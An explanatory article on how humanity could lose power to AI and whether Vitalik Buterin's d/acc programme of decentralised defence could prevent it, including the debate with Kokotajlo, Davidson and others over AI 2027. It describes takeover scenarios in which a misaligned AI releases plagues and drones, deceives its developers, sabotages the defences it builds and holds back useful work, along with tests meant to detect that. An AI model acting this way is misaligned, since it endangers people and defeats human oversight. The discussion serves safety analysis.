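# Human disempowerment by AI, and whether decentralised defence can prevent it

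## What it means for humanity to lose power to AI

Human disempowerment means that humanity as a whole loses the ability to steer its own future. The term is used in research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). It covers outcomes ranging from most people dying or sinking into poverty to people living comfortably but no longer making any important decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes disempowered humans as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

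People now influence outcomes by voting, choosing what to buy and where to work, and going on strike. Officials and soldiers also sometimes refuse orders. People lose power as these actions lose their effect, which can happen while elections are still held and the shops are full.

Iain Banks's Culture novels depict a comfortable version of this loss of power. Humans in the Culture choose to live for about 400 years and want for nothing, while AIs called Minds run everything. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, writes that the Culture was by far the most common answer when he asked people which imagined future with superintelligence they would want to live in. (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human, or group of humans, at nearly all mental work.) Buterin found it hard to see how people in such a world could be "anything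 other than pets". Some readers of Banks would happily live that way. Kulveit and colleagues would count it as an enormous loss even if the quality of life never fell, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing.

The loss of power discussed here is collective. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines a smaller kind, "situational disempowerment", which affects individuals while they use a chatbot. It considers the kind described by Kulveit and colleagues more permanent, structural and pervasive. The two may be connected. If teams of people and AI assistants outcompete people working alone, and the teams' output drifts away from what their human members value, then important work across the economy also drifts away from what people value.

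### Takeover, seizure by a few, and gradual loss

Most discussion of AI risk focuses on AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control against human wishes by force, hacking or deception. A takeover normally presupposes misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably do what the people it works for intend. The usual argument for taking the danger seriously is based on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with protection against being switched off. Because the Earth holds resources and humans can switch machines off, a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal would have reason to push humans aside. Buterin accepts this as a speculative hypothesis that has survived more than a decade of scrutiny.

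An AI takeover need not end in extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises work by Bales (2024), who distinguishes three ways humanity could lose power. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to obtain things worth having. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. People could be disenfranchised in this sense and still be healthy and well fed.

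A few people can also use AI to seize power, in which case the AI may work exactly as they wish. Coups have traditionally needed many conspirators, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a small group with highly advanced AI could do without them. Buterin argues that dictators already in office are held in check by soldiers and officials who hesitate, and that an army of robots would remove this check. *AI Behind Closed Doors* also describes how a company could gain the power of a state without anyone planning it, if governments come to depend on its systems for critical strategic operations.

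A seizure of this kind leaves some humans in charge, so whether it disempowers humanity as a whole is debatable. For nearly everyone outside the ruling group, the result is much the same as if no humans were in charge. The rulers' own position may also be insecure, since a group that has replaced its human subordinates with AI has few people left to keep that AI in check. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power is not by itself a catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who claims that it is has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why courts, elections and rivals fail to correct it.

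In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence through many separate decisions to replace them with AI, each sensible for whoever makes it, rather than through a seizure of power. CBS News, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, illustrates this with an imaginary hammer manufacturer. The owner likes her workers and does not want to dismiss them. But a competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and AI agents that run the office, and customers want the cheapest hammer, so she must do the same or go out of business. If every firm in every trade faces the same choice, human work stops mattering to production, although no one in the story wanted that.

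In the hammer example, the robots make hammers and the agents keep the accounts, as instructed. Aligned AI, which reliably does what its principals intend, would therefore not prevent the outcome, and might speed it up, because firms hand over more work to systems they can trust. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them and partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought. Once AI supplies the labour and thought, every AI system can follow its instructions while society as a whole moves away from what people want.

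That argument about incentives depends on the strong premise that AI will become a better and cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role. Earlier machines took over specific tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people could move into other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it competes with people at almost all mental tasks at once.

Measurements from 2026 give some idea of how far along that range AI has come. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at three and a half minutes. In May 2026 METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tests were unreliable beyond that length.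 Stronger models have come out since, so 16 hours is best read as a minimum. The rise shows how quickly the premise has become more plausible for software and research, the source of most of METR's tasks, but it does not show that AI could replace a nurse or a magistrate.

### How much can people lose?

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. They give the example of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who now make more elaborate traditional art than before, spread their knowledge more widely through digital media and keep stronger ties with one another, yet whose cultures remain marginal within the states around them. Human culture as a whole could become similarly marginal beside a much larger culture produced by AI.

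Absolute disempowerment means people struggle to meet basic needs, or lose basic freedoms, in a society that is rich by economic measures. Suppose AI-run businesses can use land, energy and raw materials more profitably than households can. They outbid households, and prices rise. A family might then be unable to afford heating in a year of record economic output, even though entertainment in a virtual world costs almost nothing.

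The relative version is harder to notice because ordinary statistics would show national income growing. People might live well on shares, public payments or a universal basic income while wages fell towards zero as a proportion of that income. It is unclear how long this could last, since their comfort would depend on institutions they controlled less and less. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who lose enough influence may become unable even to preserve themselves.

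### Offence, defence and the order in which technologies arrive

One family of responses tries to make attacks fail, whoever launches them. It relies on the offence–defence balance, a concept from strategic and military studies that describes how cheap and easy it is to attack compared with defending. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) expresses this balance as the investment each side needs to win. If a hospital has to spend ten pounds on computer security for every pound a hacker spends on breaking in, offence has the advantage.

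The balance between attackers and defenders can shift with how much effort both sides put in. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a 2019 analysis of cybersecurity in which Garfinkel and Dafoe found that when both sides invest little, investing a little more tends to help the attacker, but that this pattern changes once investment is high. This matters because AI makes it easier for everyone to put in more effort of many kinds.

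Writers also use "offence-defence balance" to mean different things. Some mean the temptation to strike first, others the amount of damage an attack does or how exposed a country is to blackmail. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews these meanings and concludes that working out which side is ahead is probably not very useful, because either way the task is to find technologies and policies that push the balance further towards defence. This is sound advice for policymakers deciding what to fund, but less helpful for judging whether those measures will be enough.

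Technologies can also be hard to classify as defensive or offensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of tools that find weaknesses in software, which companies can use to repair their systems and criminals can use to break into them. It also cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned the underlying intuition into a principle for governments and funders. The order in which technologies arrive affects how much harm they do, so it may help to delay or halt those that increase risk and speed up those that reduce it. Technologies worth speeding up include defences against a dangerous technology, features that make it safer, and substitutes that do the same job at lower risk. For example, clean energy technologies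 reduce the risk from fossil fuels by replacing them, and the sooner they arrive, the more warming they avert.

This approach works only if somebody can tell in advance, or at least early on, which technologies will raise or lower a given risk, and somebody can change their timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are "sometimes viable", and they offer the approach as one lens among others, not as a replacement for wider governance. In the original version of the paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), they added that the approach may still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. The principle does not specify who should hold the protective technologies, so a world government or a charity could apply it.

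Buterin gave the idea a political direction in *My techno-optimism*, which he published on 27 November 2023 in response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He proposed "d/acc", which means speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power, without relying on a central protector. The name plays on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to speed up all technological progress. He wrote that the d can stand for many things, "particularly, defense, decentralization, democracy and differential", and said the Oxford researchers' paper explained the last of these well.

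### The question

On 5 January 2025, in *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) explained the combination by removing one part at a time. He thought that accelerating and decentralising technology without paying special attention to defence might avert a worldwide dictatorship by one faction. But where attack is easier than defence, there would be a constant danger of catastrophe, or of someone posing as a protector and staying in power for good. He also thought this approach had no good answer to "the risk of humans as a whole being disempowered compared to AIs".

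He was defending d/acc and criticising decentralised acceleration without the defensive part. His remark implies that putting defence back supplies the missing answer, but he did not establish this in that passage.

The question is whether humanity as a whole would keep the ability to steer its own future if protective technologies advanced faster than dangerous ones and were in many hands, with no central authority controlling them. In an AI takeover or a coup, defenders would have an attack to repel, and the outcome would depend on whether they could hold out, scattered as they are, against the strongest AI in the world. Gradual disempowerment involves no attacker, so it is not obvious what they would be defending against.

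## The case for decentralised defence

Buterin's case begins with a claim about politics that does not depend on AI. *My techno-optimism* argues that people who can easily defend themselves can sustain freer government. His main example is Switzerland, which leaves much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He credits its survival under heavy political pressure partly to good strategy and partly to the Alps. He also cites Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia, where the anthropologist James C. Scott described peoples who used the mountains to stay out of reach of states. Buterin sees the opposite result on the open Eurasian steppe, where little stops an army. When attack is easy, he expects war followed by rule by the strongest.

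These examples are hand-picked, and it is easy to find counterexamples, such as Denmark, which is flat and democratic, and Afghanistan, which is mountainous and undemocratic. Strong defences can also protect a tyrant. Buterin acknowledges this in *d/acc*, saying he wants defence like Switzerland's, not like that of the lords and castles of feudal Europe. A castle kept out the lord's own peasants as well as invaders. Easy defence therefore helps freedom only if ordinary people control the defences, which is why Buterin ties defence to decentralisation.

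Good defences also leave a community with fewer decisions about whom to punish. Governments have less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers if software is secure, and less reason to go after people who spread disease if vaccines arrive quickly. Buterin saw how hard decisions about punishment are while advising Gitcoin Grants, which funds projects in the Ethereum community through a matching scheme. After some of the money went to Twitter personalities whom part of the community disliked, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. "Lots of people hated it", he reports. He concluded that groups without a central authority are much better at rewarding what they like than at dealing with harm, and that this is why even democratic organisations often leave decisions about harm to a small board.

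Denmark has no mountains to protect it, but technology can make a country harder to attack in other ways. Technology can also remove protection that people already have. Buterin quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Distance once limited how closely rulers could control people and let opponents regroup in remote places. Modern transport weakened that protection in the twentieth century. He fears that AI will remove what is left, because a government could watch everyone without employing large numbers of people to do it.

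### Four domains

Buterin sorts defensive technologies into four domains. Two concern the physical world, one covering large things such as buildings and power lines and the other covering biology. The other two concern information, and he separates them by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. He uses "cyber defence" for protection against attacks where nearly everyone agrees, such as a break-in to a bank account. He uses "information defence" for tools that deal with cases where people may disagree, such as when someone spreads a claim that others consider false.

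In the physical domain, he considers resilient infrastructure more underrated than missile shields because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains. He cites Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion, as a working technology. But one company, SpaceX, runs Starlink and can decide where it works, so it is a better example of defence than of decentralisation. Solar panels and batteries, which he also recommends, are good examples of both.

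Air filtering is the simplest working technology for defence against biological threats. A filter removes airborne particles whether or not anyone has identified the virus they carry, and the people in the room do not have to do anything. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a 2021 windfall of Shiba Inu cryptocurrency, has paid for work on filtering, ultraviolet lamps, vaccines and cheap tests, and requires the projects to be open source. Buterin wants people around the world to have a vaccine or similar protection within a month of a pandemic starting, one that local facilities can make and people can take as a nasal spray.

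One form of cyber defence already in many phones is a separate security chip, which can stay protected even if someone hacks the rest of the phone. Buterin also considers zero-knowledge proofs very important. These are a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. For example, a person could prove their citizenship without revealing their identity. Such proofs have political value because websites that cannot distinguish people from spam bots often demand logins or block whole countries they consider untrustworthy.

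Buterin's example of information defence is Community Notes, the feature on X (formerly Twitter) that lets users attach corrections to posts. Its algorithm selects notes that people across the political spectrum approve of, so a large faction cannot get a note selected through numbers alone. Buterin admits he can be "justifiably accused of shoehorning" here, since some of the tools he includes help well-meaning people reach agreement rather than defend against attackers.

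It is unclear who would pay for all this. Companies often make money by controlling something their customers need, and d/acc tries to leave as few such points of control as possible. In January 2025 Buterin conceded in *d/acc* that the leading projects in most of these areas, including vaccines and hardware, were proprietary. He proposed "deep funding", in which human jurors compare pairs of projects and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgements to many more. The scheme was new then, and filtering the air in every school would cost far more than maintaining open-source software.

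### Why he keeps all three parts

Buterin wants technology to be decentralised and accelerating as well as defensive. Someone could accept his case for defence, which rests on the danger of catastrophe or of a permanent protector, and still want a central authority to provide it. Buterin replies that the danger often comes from the centre. He cites Covid, saying that government-funded research may have caused the pandemic, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and that compulsory measures led to a political backlash. The origin of the virus is still disputed, so the point about the World Health Organization carries more weight. When many countries rely on one authority, they all share its mistakes. He thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects governments to exempt their own militaries from any safety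 rules.

Buterin also doubts that people would accept a central authority for AI. In 2023 he ran nine small polls on social media, asking whether people would rather see one body monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or have everyone wait ten years. The polls named different candidates for the monopoly, including a corporation, a government and a multinational body. A majority chose to wait in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them, though Buterin's followers are not representative of the public.

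Buterin gives two reasons for including acceleration in a plan for safety. The first is that technology and economic growth have done people enormous good, so delay would deprive them of further benefits. The second is that whoever cheats will get ahead unless a totalitarian government enforces the delay. He accepts that restraint sometimes works, as with nuclear non-proliferation, but says it cannot work forever. Non-proliferation is a significant exception, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970.

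Vitalik Buterin said in a February 2026 post that he favoured choosing a positive direction over "undifferentiated acceleration", as Coinspeaker reported in *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026).

### How layers of defence combine

Buterin opens *d/acc* with a story set in 2042. A new virus appears, and within a day of scientists sequencing it, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Most buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Two months later the outbreak is over, although simulations suggest that twenty years earlier the disease might have been five times worse than Covid.

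The story relies on the way partial defences multiply. Epidemiologists use R for the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. Suppose a defence covers a share of the population and prevents a share of the transmission among those it covers. Then:

R = starting R × (1 − coverage × effectiveness), with one such bracket for each layer.

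Only the 60% in this example comes from Buterin, and the other numbers are illustrative. Suppose R starts at 3 and air filtering halves it to 1.5. If 60% of people then wear masks and isolate, and this is 70% effective, R falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.87. A hundred cases then lead to 87 new ones, those lead to 76, and by the tenth round there are about 25 new cases.

Filtering alone would leave R at 1.5, and masks and isolation alone would leave it at 1.74, so neither layer would stop the outbreak without the other. The two layers together stop it, even though four people in ten ignore the advice. This suits a decentralised strategy, since the authorities do not need to force anyone to comply.

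The calculation assumes that the threat stays the same, but natural selection favours variants that get past people's defences, and an intelligent attacker could study the defences and plan around them. The table also changes only one factor at a time.

| What changes | Starting R | After air filtering | After masks and isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| Rumours cut the share who follow the advice from 60% to 45% | 3 | 1.5 | 1.03 |
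| The virus evades many tests, so masks and isolation are only 30% effective | 3 | 1.5 | 1.23 |
| The virus is twice as contagious | 6 | 3 | 1.74 |
| The virus spreads by touch, so filters do nothing and the other measures are 40% effective | 3 | 3 | 2.28 |

Any one of these changes is enough to make the outbreak grow again, though some are harder for an attacker than others. Altering a virus's genes may help it evade a test that looks for a known sequence, but a filter removes particles whatever their genes, so the attacker would have to find another way into the body. Defenders can adapt too, as they do in the story when they update their air testers, so the outcome depends largely on which side adapts faster. The formula also overstates the protection if one trick defeats several layers at once, as in the last row of the table.

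### Hacking, plague and persuasion

Buterin applies d/acc to AI takeover by matching each method an AI might use with a defence. People need cyber defence against an AI that would hack the world's computers, biological defence against one that would release a plague, and information defence against one that would persuade them to trust it or to distrust one another. This list leaves out drones and other physical weapons, which he discussed six months later.

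That was in his reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and lets them spread quietly until they have infected almost everyone. It then triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones kill most of the survivors.

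Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, grants much of this for the sake of argument, including that superhuman AI arrives by 2027, though he expects it later, and that superintelligence is dangerous by default. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI vast new powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly as they are, even though it includes cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

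He thinks the plague could fail because several defences would reduce its spread. He roughly estimates that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling people immediately that they are infected by a factor of 3, and strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5. These multiply to 18, and he puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20, which he says would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

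This is optimistic. Epidemiologists usually give measles an R of 12 to 18 among people with no immunity, so a tenfold cut would not stop it. The threefold cut also requires more cooperation than his 2042 story does. If only 60% of people isolate, even perfect isolation cuts transmission only 2.5-fold.

The attack in *AI 2027* also depends on secrecy. Buterin doubts that a weapon could reach nearly everyone unnoticed if many places continuously sequenced the genetic material around them. Standard PCR tests would not be enough, because they detect only known sequences. He concedes that his argument does not cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules), but he does not think either would give the AI a sudden, clean victory.

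He does not expect humanity to come through such a war unharmed. He hopes that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an already powerful AI from attacking, because it has a lot to lose. However, if the AI's chances improve with time, the risk of failure may only persuade it to wait.

He thinks hacking could fail because computer security will eventually favour defenders. At first, an attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would discover many flaws. Once developers have similar tools, they can find the flaws before releasing their software. They can also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. His evidence for the trend is thin, since he extrapolates from a survey of bug rates that he had an AI tool compile. He also argues that if millions of superintelligent AIs cannot write secure code for the systems that keep people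 alive, superintelligence must be less powerful than the scenario supposes. That is a fair point about what is possible, but it does not help the defenders if all of those AIs work for the attacker.

By September 2026, Buterin wanted developers to verify whole programs. In 2025 he had expected flaws to persist in less critical components and had not thought this a serious danger. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* reports his view that an AI able to prove difficult theorems could also prove that a program is secure. The difficulty is defining "secure", because a definition can exceed a thousand lines and still miss something important. He also said that almost 90% of his wealth was in cryptocurrency, so he could lose a lot of money if he is wrong.

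He would counter persuasion by giving people AI that runs on their own devices and serves their interests. Someone facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from a system only slightly less capable. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans for suspicious links and rumours on the user's phone. He also wants people to get information from a wider range of sources, so that no single platform can mislead everyone.

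Buterin accepts that getting everyone to use such tools on the scenario's timetable would be very hard. He suggests that protecting the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the crucial decisions may be enough. This is more practical, but it makes everyone else's safety depend on a small group, which d/acc is supposed to avoid.

He sets three conditions for these defences to work. Local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control must run physical security, including protection against diseases and drones. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack all their defences at once. And it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to make the effort to defend themselves. He thinks the first condition may or may not be met, depending on what governments choose over the next few years. The first condition also depends on the second, because a police force will not stay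 independent for long if someone else controls its computers.

All three are more likely to hold if no AI is far ahead of the others. Buterin says that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else, and much of the criticism of his essay concerns this gap. He also opposes a race to build one well-behaved AI that dominates the rest, because nobody could resist that AI if it became misaligned. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a central system for hunting attackers and turn it against people.

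### Buying time

People working on AI safety raised the objection to Buterin's 2023 essay that he found most compelling. They said his defences might take half a century to be ready, while superintelligence might be only six years away. He admitted that he had not proposed any specific way to slow dangerous AI, and in January 2025 he suggested legal liability and a way to pause advanced hardware as stopgaps.

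In October 2026, Buterin returned to the need for time when he backed the Chinese company Moonshot AI for leaving advanced offensive hacking skills out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model. According to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, he said the world needed as much time as possible to check old code and verify new code before the most powerful cyberattacks arrived. He considered restricting what a model can do much less harmful than restricting who can use it. He feared that restricting users could lead to identity checks for every interaction with AI and to a society in which people's access depends on their nationality and credentials.

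On 8 November he supported slowing the growth of AI data centres. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) sets out his reasoning. Better algorithms will let existing data centres do in four years, or probably sooner, what larger ones could do in two. Waiting therefore loses little and gives the world time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological threats. But by the same estimate, the slowdown gains two years at most, which is not long for refitting buildings and replacing insecure software around the world.

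Later that month Buterin attacked "Plan C", which Scott Alexander had defended. Under this plan, careful AI companies build the most dangerous systems first, with as large a lead as possible, use the lead to make them safe, and release them just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues that this amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalistic race for dominance, because both plans rely on the good side getting there first. He claims only medium confidence in this view, and thinks that anyone more certain about where AI is going is "totally crazy". EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he wants more people to have defensive capacity and access to open-weight AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run.

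### What his defences leave unsolved

After describing the four domains of his strategy in 2023, Buterin acknowledged that they did not yet address "the big elephant in the room: superintelligent AI". One possible answer was what he calls polytheistic AI, a world with many strong AIs in which none can dominate the rest, but he doubted that this balance would last.

His doubts came partly from experience. Ethereum's community tries to keep any one program from running more than half of its network. The share of the most popular program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to below 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it. He thought superintelligent AIs would be harder to keep in balance, because the strongest might improve itself and pull ahead, and humans would be too weak to do anything about it. By July 2025 he was more hopeful, and said people can still adjust how much power the leading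 AI has over everyone else.

Even a lasting balance of power would not solve what Vitalik Buterin calls the "humans as pets" problem. In *My techno-optimism*, he observes that when people in the Culture novels do something important, they are usually acting as pawns of the Minds. He considers the arrangement in *Star Trek*, where humans still give the orders to their computers, very unstable. He argues that a human in command would be less intelligent and less well informed than the machine, so if civilisations compete at all, those that let the machines decide will outperform those that insist on human control.

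AIs might also persuade people to release them from human control. Buterin asks the reader to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old. He suspects that, given enough time to talk, the slave could persuade the child to sign a paper granting freedom.

The comparison assumes that the AI wants to be free, which an aligned AI might not. The argument from competition is stronger because it holds even if the machines are obedient, as with the hammer manufacturer. Clean air and secure software would not prevent disempowerment through competition.

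In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss the risk of depending too much on automated systems in everyday life, and "sanctuary technology", which keeps people safe without taking away their freedom or agency.

Buterin proposes that people use AI as a tool and eventually merge with it, to avoid becoming its pets. In *d/acc* he admitted that this proposal had felt disconnected from his argument for defence, but he now sees links between the two. Brain–computer interfaces, for example, might let people share their thoughts and intentions in much more detail, which he thinks would help with both information defence and keeping up with machines.

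## The argument that the strongest AI decides the outcome

Buterin's plan for holding off a hostile superintelligence relies on people having AI of nearly equal strength on their side, and his critics doubt that they would. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a passage-by-passage commentary on Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo (2025) thinks the world might cope with misaligned AIs that are weaker than the leading ones, but not with leading AIs that are misaligned. On this view, the main task is to make sure that the strongest AIs at any given time are trustworthy, because filters, vaccines and secure software will not hold against them if they aren't.

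Kokotajlo shares Buterin's worry about treating a single dominant AI as the only way forward, and agrees that hostility to open-source AI carries risks. He also accepts that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, and that defenders would have a better chance if superhuman AI arrived later. But he thinks the outlook would still be grim once a company and the US government trusted an AI that was deceiving them.

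### Who would build the defences?

Buterin had complained that *AI 2027* gives the leading AI enormous new powers and leaves everyone else's defences roughly where they were. Kokotajlo replies that few competitors remain by then. He imagines the leading AI companies spending 2028 buying, merging with or crushing their rivals. In his scenario, nearly all of the world's many new technologies come from two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. In their rush, neither made its AI trustworthy, though OpenBrain wrongly believes it did.

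A hospital buying protection against plague in 2029 would therefore be buying it from the AI that was planning the plague. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the AIs could fail to produce a defence that stood in the way of a takeover, or produce a poor version of it. A commenter called Viliam suggested that an AI might design a deadly virus and then supply filters that stop every virus except that one. This would be difficult because anyone can test a filter by blowing smoke or salt particles through it. Sabotaging a vaccine or a diagnostic test would be easier, since few people could check one without help from AI.

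Kokotajlo makes the same objection to Buterin's defence against persuasion, which would give politicians and officials an AI adviser slightly less capable than the AI trying to persuade them. He sees no suitable company to supply one. DeepCent might have a system of about the right strength, but American leaders would not trust it, and he thinks they would be right not to.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, thought it would be harder for an AI to secretly hold back useful work. Suppose OpenBrain's employees want better defences because they do not want to die. They ask the AI for its 50 most promising projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts propose an excellent idea that the AI left out, the employees have some evidence that the AI is holding back. They can then train it to stop, which might even remove the misalignment.

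Kokotajlo was not persuaded. He compared the employees to the public today, which does not want OpenAI to gather unaccountable power. Outside experts could list ten reforms to prevent this, and OpenAI might well be carrying out none of them. Hardly anyone would treat that as proof of bad intentions, because people disagree about what a responsible company would do. An AI could likewise fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop it.

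Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thought the comparison understated the employees' power, because a company's whole staff has far more control over its AI than a few charities have over OpenAI. If everyone at OpenBrain wanted the defences and ran Davidson's test, he expected a substantial effect. Kokotajlo conceded that this would differ from the situation he had been imagining, in which the leaders trusted the AI and a few junior employees did not.

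Davidson's test can only show that the AI has left out ideas that human experts can think of. If they can't think of the crucial defence, both lists will omit it and the AI will pass. Training could also teach the AI to match the experts' list without changing its goals. Davidson hoped that what the AI learned would carry over to other work, but he thought the company was unlikely to make so much effort, and he was unsure how much it would help. His method is therefore most useful early on, while experts can still judge the AI's work and managers are still suspicious enough to check it.

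### Attacks that nobody has listed

Buterin argued that hacking, plague and persuasion could each fail as ways for an AI to disempower humans. Demski objected that a misaligned superintelligence would probably find a better method than any plan people could describe. A chess beginner can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play, and blocking three familiar openings would not change the result.

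This argument is a good reason not to treat a list of blocked attacks as proof of safety. It is a less convincing reason to abandon defence, because no evidence about any particular defence could count against it. An attacker still has to affect people through something, such as the air, their food or the machines they depend on, and protecting these makes many unknown attacks harder. How much harder is uncertain. Chess is a poor guide because its players start with equal pieces, whereas the attacker in *AI 2027* has most of the resources as well as greater skill.

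Some dangers might be impossible to defend against. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) uses "recipes for ruin" for cheap, simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Many would work only in some circumstances. For example, a germ that kills one population may be harmless to another that is immune. Nielsen calls a recipe "dominant" if it would be extremely difficult to defend against whatever other technologies people had. His extreme example is an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. He takes self-replicating machines more seriously. If a dominant recipe exists, the only protection may be to stop people from developing the technology that leads to it.

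Kokotajlo also questions Buterin's preference for protecting potential victims over going after attackers. He would choose protection where it works, but societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they cannot make everyone impossible to kill. He thinks protection is also not enough against superintelligence. France might protect its power grid from hacking and still lose a war against robot armies built by the world's two largest economies. Finnveden suggested that a government could buy AI for different military units from different companies, so that no single AI commanded the whole force. Kokotajlo thought the US could do this but would not, because it would slow the race with China and the government would already trust OpenBrain.

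Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, doubted that defences would arrive in time. He had not yet read Buterin's essay and was addressing the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead of destructive AI. He asked why, before chatbot-induced psychosis appeared, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of it. He added that even Covid had not led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous or to invest heavily in fast defences.

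The psychosis example is weak on its own, because companies had little reason to prepare for a harm that few people expected. But Buterin's own evidence supports Yudkowsky's pattern. *My techno-optimism* cites cleaner air and the recovery of the ozone layer to show that people can fix the problems their technology causes. London's Great Smog came in 1952, decades after the city's air pollution had peaked, and countries agreed to protect the ozone layer in response to damage already under way. People had time to learn from these mistakes, which they would not have after a successful AI takeover.

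### A race between two timetables

Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how far behind the defenders could safely be. Kokotajlo thought that even if someone had an aligned AI, a six-month lag would probably be too long, because the stronger AI could find a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their work. Davidson thought six months would be fine, since both a takeover and large-scale physical defences would take years.

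Their disagreement can be written as an inequality. Start counting when the leading AI first becomes able to plan a takeover. Defence holds if:

defenders' lag + time to build and install defences < attacker's preparation time.

Suppose the defenders get AI of similar strength 6 months after an attacker does and need 18 months to equip enough buildings, computers and borders, while the attacker needs 36 months to prepare. The defenders finish in month 24, a year before the attacker is ready. These numbers are illustrative, although 36 months is close to the gap in *AI 2027* between superhuman AI in 2027 and the attack in mid-2030. The table changes one assumption at a time.

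| What changes | Defences ready (month) | Attack ready (month) | Does defence hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 + 18 = 24 | 36 | Yes |
| Making their AI trustworthy costs the defenders another year | 18 + 18 = 36 | 36 | No |
| The defenders start building only after a first disaster in month 20 | 20 + 18 = 38 | 36 | No |
| Hidden sabotage doubles the building time | 6 + 36 = 42 | 36 | No |
| The attacker finds a method that needs little construction | 6 + 18 = 24 | 12 | No |

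Kokotajlo rejects the figure of 6 for the lag. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader while AI was rapidly improving itself, and at least one of them had an aligned AI. But he expects careful companies to fall further behind than that, because making AI trustworthy takes extra work. If none of them manages it, the lag never ends and the other numbers do not matter. He also doubts the figure of 18, since the leading AI may interfere with building the defences. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that building would start late, and Demski objects that people may build the wrong defences.

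Davidson's confidence rests on the figure of 36. An AI that killed everyone before it had robots to run the power stations would soon have no electricity, so it would first have to build a large part of an economy. This is a strong reason to expect a long preparation if the AI aims to replace people completely. It is a weaker reason if the AI only wants control, because it could leave people alive to run the power stations.

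Buterin argues that defenders also benefit from faster construction, but whether they still finish first depends on the lag. Suppose robots speed up all construction by the same factor, k, and the lag stays at 6 months. The defences are ready before the attack only if 6 + 18/k is less than 36/k, which means k must be below 3. If construction is four times faster, the defences are ready after 10.5 months and the attack after 9. With a lag of 3 months, the defenders would finish first at any speed-up below six times.

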